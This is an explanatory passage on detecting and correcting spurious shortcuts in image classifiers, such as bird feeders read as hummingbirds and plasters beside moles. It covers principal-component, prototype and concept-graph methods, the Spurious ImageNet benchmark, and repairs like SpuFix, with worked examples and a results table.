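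αₗ = *s*ₗ × ((**ψ** − **ψ̄**) · **v**ₗ),

and the logit is *b* plus the sum of the entries of **ψ̄** plus all the αₗ.

Suppose the class "hummingbird" has one channel for birds and one for feeders, the average **ψ̄** is (3, 1), and *b* is zero. A photograph of a large feeder and a small bird has **ψ** = (1, 4). If the two components line up with the channels, the bird component contributes 1 − 3 = −2 and the feeder component contributes 4 − 1 = 3. Adding these to the average logit, 3 + 1 = 4, gives a logit of 5, which matches 1 + 4.

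Neuhaus and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. In such a network, adjusting a grey image to increase one component produces a recognisable picture instead of noise. For each class, a person looked at ten components, each shown as a generated picture, the five training images with the highest values, and heat maps. The person marked a component as spurious if all three pointed to something other than the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all classes. A second person then checked the results, which left 322 spurious components in 233 classes.

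One fault involved bird feeders, which were visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images. Neuhaus and colleagues compared a method based on principal components with an earlier one that inspects each class's five most important channels. On the same network, the earlier method missed the feeder. Its five channels all picked out similar images, whereas principal components are perpendicular and tend to show different groups of images.

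The final step used real photographs, which avoid the artificial edges that cutting and pasting can create. The photographs contained the suspected feature but not the class object. The classifiers labelled feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus plants as koalas. They also labelled some pictures of bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, although "bee" is an ImageNet class.

Neuhaus and colleagues turned such photographs into a benchmark, *Spurious ImageNet*, with 75 images for each of 100 features. They accepted an image only if at least two of four classifiers mislabelled it. The benchmark therefore shows that the faults exist and allows comparisons between models, but it can't show how often a classifier mislabels an ordinary picture of a feeder.

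### Cartons, cats and blurred ties

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, also describe each image by one vector, but each entry measures how relevant one channel was to the prediction. They fit several Gaussian distributions to each class's vectors and treat the mean of each distribution as a *prototype*, a typical way of reaching that prediction. Subtracting the prototype from a new image's vector shows which channels contributed more or less than usual.

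In the prototype for "carton", a grey Chinese watermark had the highest relevance. This fits Anders and colleagues' finding that pasting such Chinese characters into images reduced VGG-16's accuracy. The shortcut was typical of the class, so a search limited to outliers could have missed it. Among the outliers, Dreyer and colleagues found a cluster of images of tiger cats sitting in cartons, where features of the cat raised the score for "carton".

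A blurred picture from outside ImageNet exposed another fault. VGG-16 labelled it "Windsor tie", and the picture's relevance vector was close to a prototype for that class because blur was important to both. Many of the training pictures of ties had a low resolution. It is plausible that VGG-16 learned to associate blur with ties, but one image isn't enough to establish this. A direct test would be to blur sharp photographs from many classes and count how many the model then labels "Windsor tie".

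Dreyer and colleagues' results also suggest that relevances work better than activations for the grouping step. They took images from eight related animal classes at a time and assigned each image to the nearest prototype. With ResNet-18, they chose the right class 66.5% of the time using relevances and 41.6% using average activations. Some of this gap may come from the class weights, which are used to compute the relevances but not the activations, so the advantage may be smaller for finding subgroups within one class.

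### When one vector per image is enough

A sample-level feature is enough to find a pattern that appears in only some of a class's images, such as the feeder, the cats, the watermark or blur. Dividing a blurred image into regions would add little because the blur covers all of it.

Region-level features are needed when the suspicious pattern nearly always appears with the object, as people do in the tench photographs. They also help show what a whole-image component responds to. For example, Neuhaus and colleagues used heat maps to check that the evidence for each spurious component lay mostly outside the object.

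### Two individual errors

Shortcuts affect many images, but these features can also be used to study single errors. Kim and colleagues used their graph of concepts across ResNet-50's layers to examine why the network misclassified two individual images.

In the first case, the network labelled a tiger cat as a boxer, a breed of dog. Concepts for striped faces and legs in the lower half of the picture supported "tiger cat", but a concept in the upper half supported "boxer" and outweighed them.

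In the second, they altered a photograph of a border collie with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly to favour a chosen wrong answer. The network then labelled the dog a sea slug. In the graph, a concept for black and white stripes, which normally came from the dog's fur, combined with a weak "sea-slug wrinkle" concept to support the wrong class.

Both explanations are single examples of what the graph can suggest. To test the first, an analyst could suppress the boxer concept in the original activations, check whether "tiger cat" returns, and repeat the test on other misclassified cats.

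### Repairs and their cost

The simplest repair is to delete the affected images and retrain, but this also discards any useful information in them. Anders and colleagues tried two alternatives, the first of which is to add the shortcut to training images from other classes, so that it no longer predicts one label, and then continue training.

This first method was tested on handwritten digits, with 20% of the images of one digit tinted in a distinctive colour. When every test image was tinted, accuracy fell to as little as 10% in some networks. Further training with tinted examples of all ten digits restored it to nearly the usual 99%. On ImageNet, accuracy on ordinary images did not visibly fall compared with a network given the same amount of further training without added shortcuts. With jigsaw lines pasted over every image, the repaired network's accuracy recovered to about 50%, and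 for some weaker patterns the repair made little difference.

Their second method needs no retraining. It uses a probe to find the shortcut's direction **v**, scaled to length one, and replaces each activation vector **x** with

**x** − ((**x** − **z**) · **v**) **v**,

where **z** is the average for images without the shortcut. Every image then has the same value along **v**. If **v** were the grass channel of the toy map and its average were 0.5, the vectors (2, 1) and (0, 2) would become (2, 0.5) and (0, 0.5). The network could no longer use grass as a shortcut, but it also couldn't use it for anything else.

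Anders and colleagues applied this method to a VGG-16 that classified skin lesions from the ISIC 2019 dataset with 82% accuracy. Coloured plasters appeared only beside harmless moles, so a plaster might lead the network to label a cancer as harmless. Adding the plaster direction to the activations of a late layer lowered the average probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.11 and raised the average for "mole" from 0.51 to 0.94. The repair almost restored the original values.

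However, the repair removes the same direction that had just been added, so this recovery is weak evidence about real plasters. Heat maps of three real photographs, which bear more directly on the question, show relevance moving from the plasters to the moles after the repair. Pasting plasters beside photographs of cancers would be a better test.

The same repair worked less well on a network that classified faces as male or female with 94% accuracy and used shirt collars as evidence for "male". It corrected a larger share of the wrong answers than it spoiled of the right ones, but there were far more right answers, so overall accuracy fell. The collar direction also included visible ears. The repair did not reliably reduce the relevance of collars on women, probably because nearly all the collars in the data belonged to men.

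Neuhaus and colleagues propose a repair called *SpuFix*, which subtracts a spurious component's contribution from the logit when that contribution is positive. In the hummingbird example, it would remove the feeder's 3 and lower the logit from 5 to 2. To repair a different network, they find the direction in that network's features that varies most closely with the original component across the class's training images.

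The table shows the results for convolutional networks. The benchmark score is the chance that the classifier gives a higher probability for a class to a real image of that class than to an image showing only the spurious feature, averaged over 100 classes. A perfect classifier would score 1.

| Network | Benchmark score, before and after | ImageNet accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.630, 0.763 | 57.4%, 56.8% |
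| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803, 0.819 | 84.8%, 84.8% |
| EfficientNetV2-L, larger training set | 0.893, 0.898 | 86.8%, 86.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L, larger training set | 0.910, 0.913 | 87.0%, 87.0% |

SpuFix barely reduces accuracy, but its benefit is large only for the robust ResNet-50. That network supplied the components and helped to select the benchmark images, so its low score before the fix is partly due to that selection. Neuhaus and colleagues consider the network's 0.6-point loss in accuracy partly desirable, because in classes such as "puck" the cropped test image often doesn't show the object, and the network could only have classified it correctly by using the surroundings.

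Pretraining ConvNeXt-L on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with many more classes, helped much more than SpuFix did. Bird feeders and eucalyptus have their own labels there, so pretraining encourages the network to distinguish them from hummingbirds and koalas. Some classes, including "flagpole", were still strongly affected.

### Shortcuts that the search misses

A shortcut that is equally strong in every image of a class doesn't create a separate group. If every hummingbird photograph had the same feeder, the feeder's contribution would be part of the average **ψ̄**, and none of the components would show it. SpuFix wouldn't remove it either. To find such a shortcut, the analyst needs images from another source, or regions that separate the feeder from the bird.

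An analyst who looks only at activations can miss a shortcut even when it appears in only some of the images. Anders and colleagues added a small grey patch to 25% of the aeroplane images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and trained a network on them. When they searched for the patched images among the outliers in the network's hidden activations, they did hardly better than chance. The same search worked perfectly when they put the patch on 10% of all the images and relabelled those images as aeroplanes. Those images were mostly of cats, ships and other things that looked out of place among aeroplanes, while the patched images in the first test still looked like aeroplanes.

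Clustering attributions is more sensitive but still misses some faults. In the experiment with tinted digits, it revealed most of the colour shortcuts. For the digit 8, however, the clusters hardly separated, even though the network often mistook other digits in the colour used for 8s for an 8.

Shortcuts that cover the whole image are also easy to overlook in a heat map, because no region stands out. Many heat maps add up the relevance of the three colour channels, which hides a dependence on colour, so Anders and colleagues kept the channels separate for the tinted digits. Differences between cameras or scanners can be even harder to spot, because people may miss them when looking at the right group of images. Neuhaus and colleagues cite a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify the hospital an image came from and performed poorly at other hospitals. Testing on images from a new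 source guards against such faults better than inspecting more clusters does.
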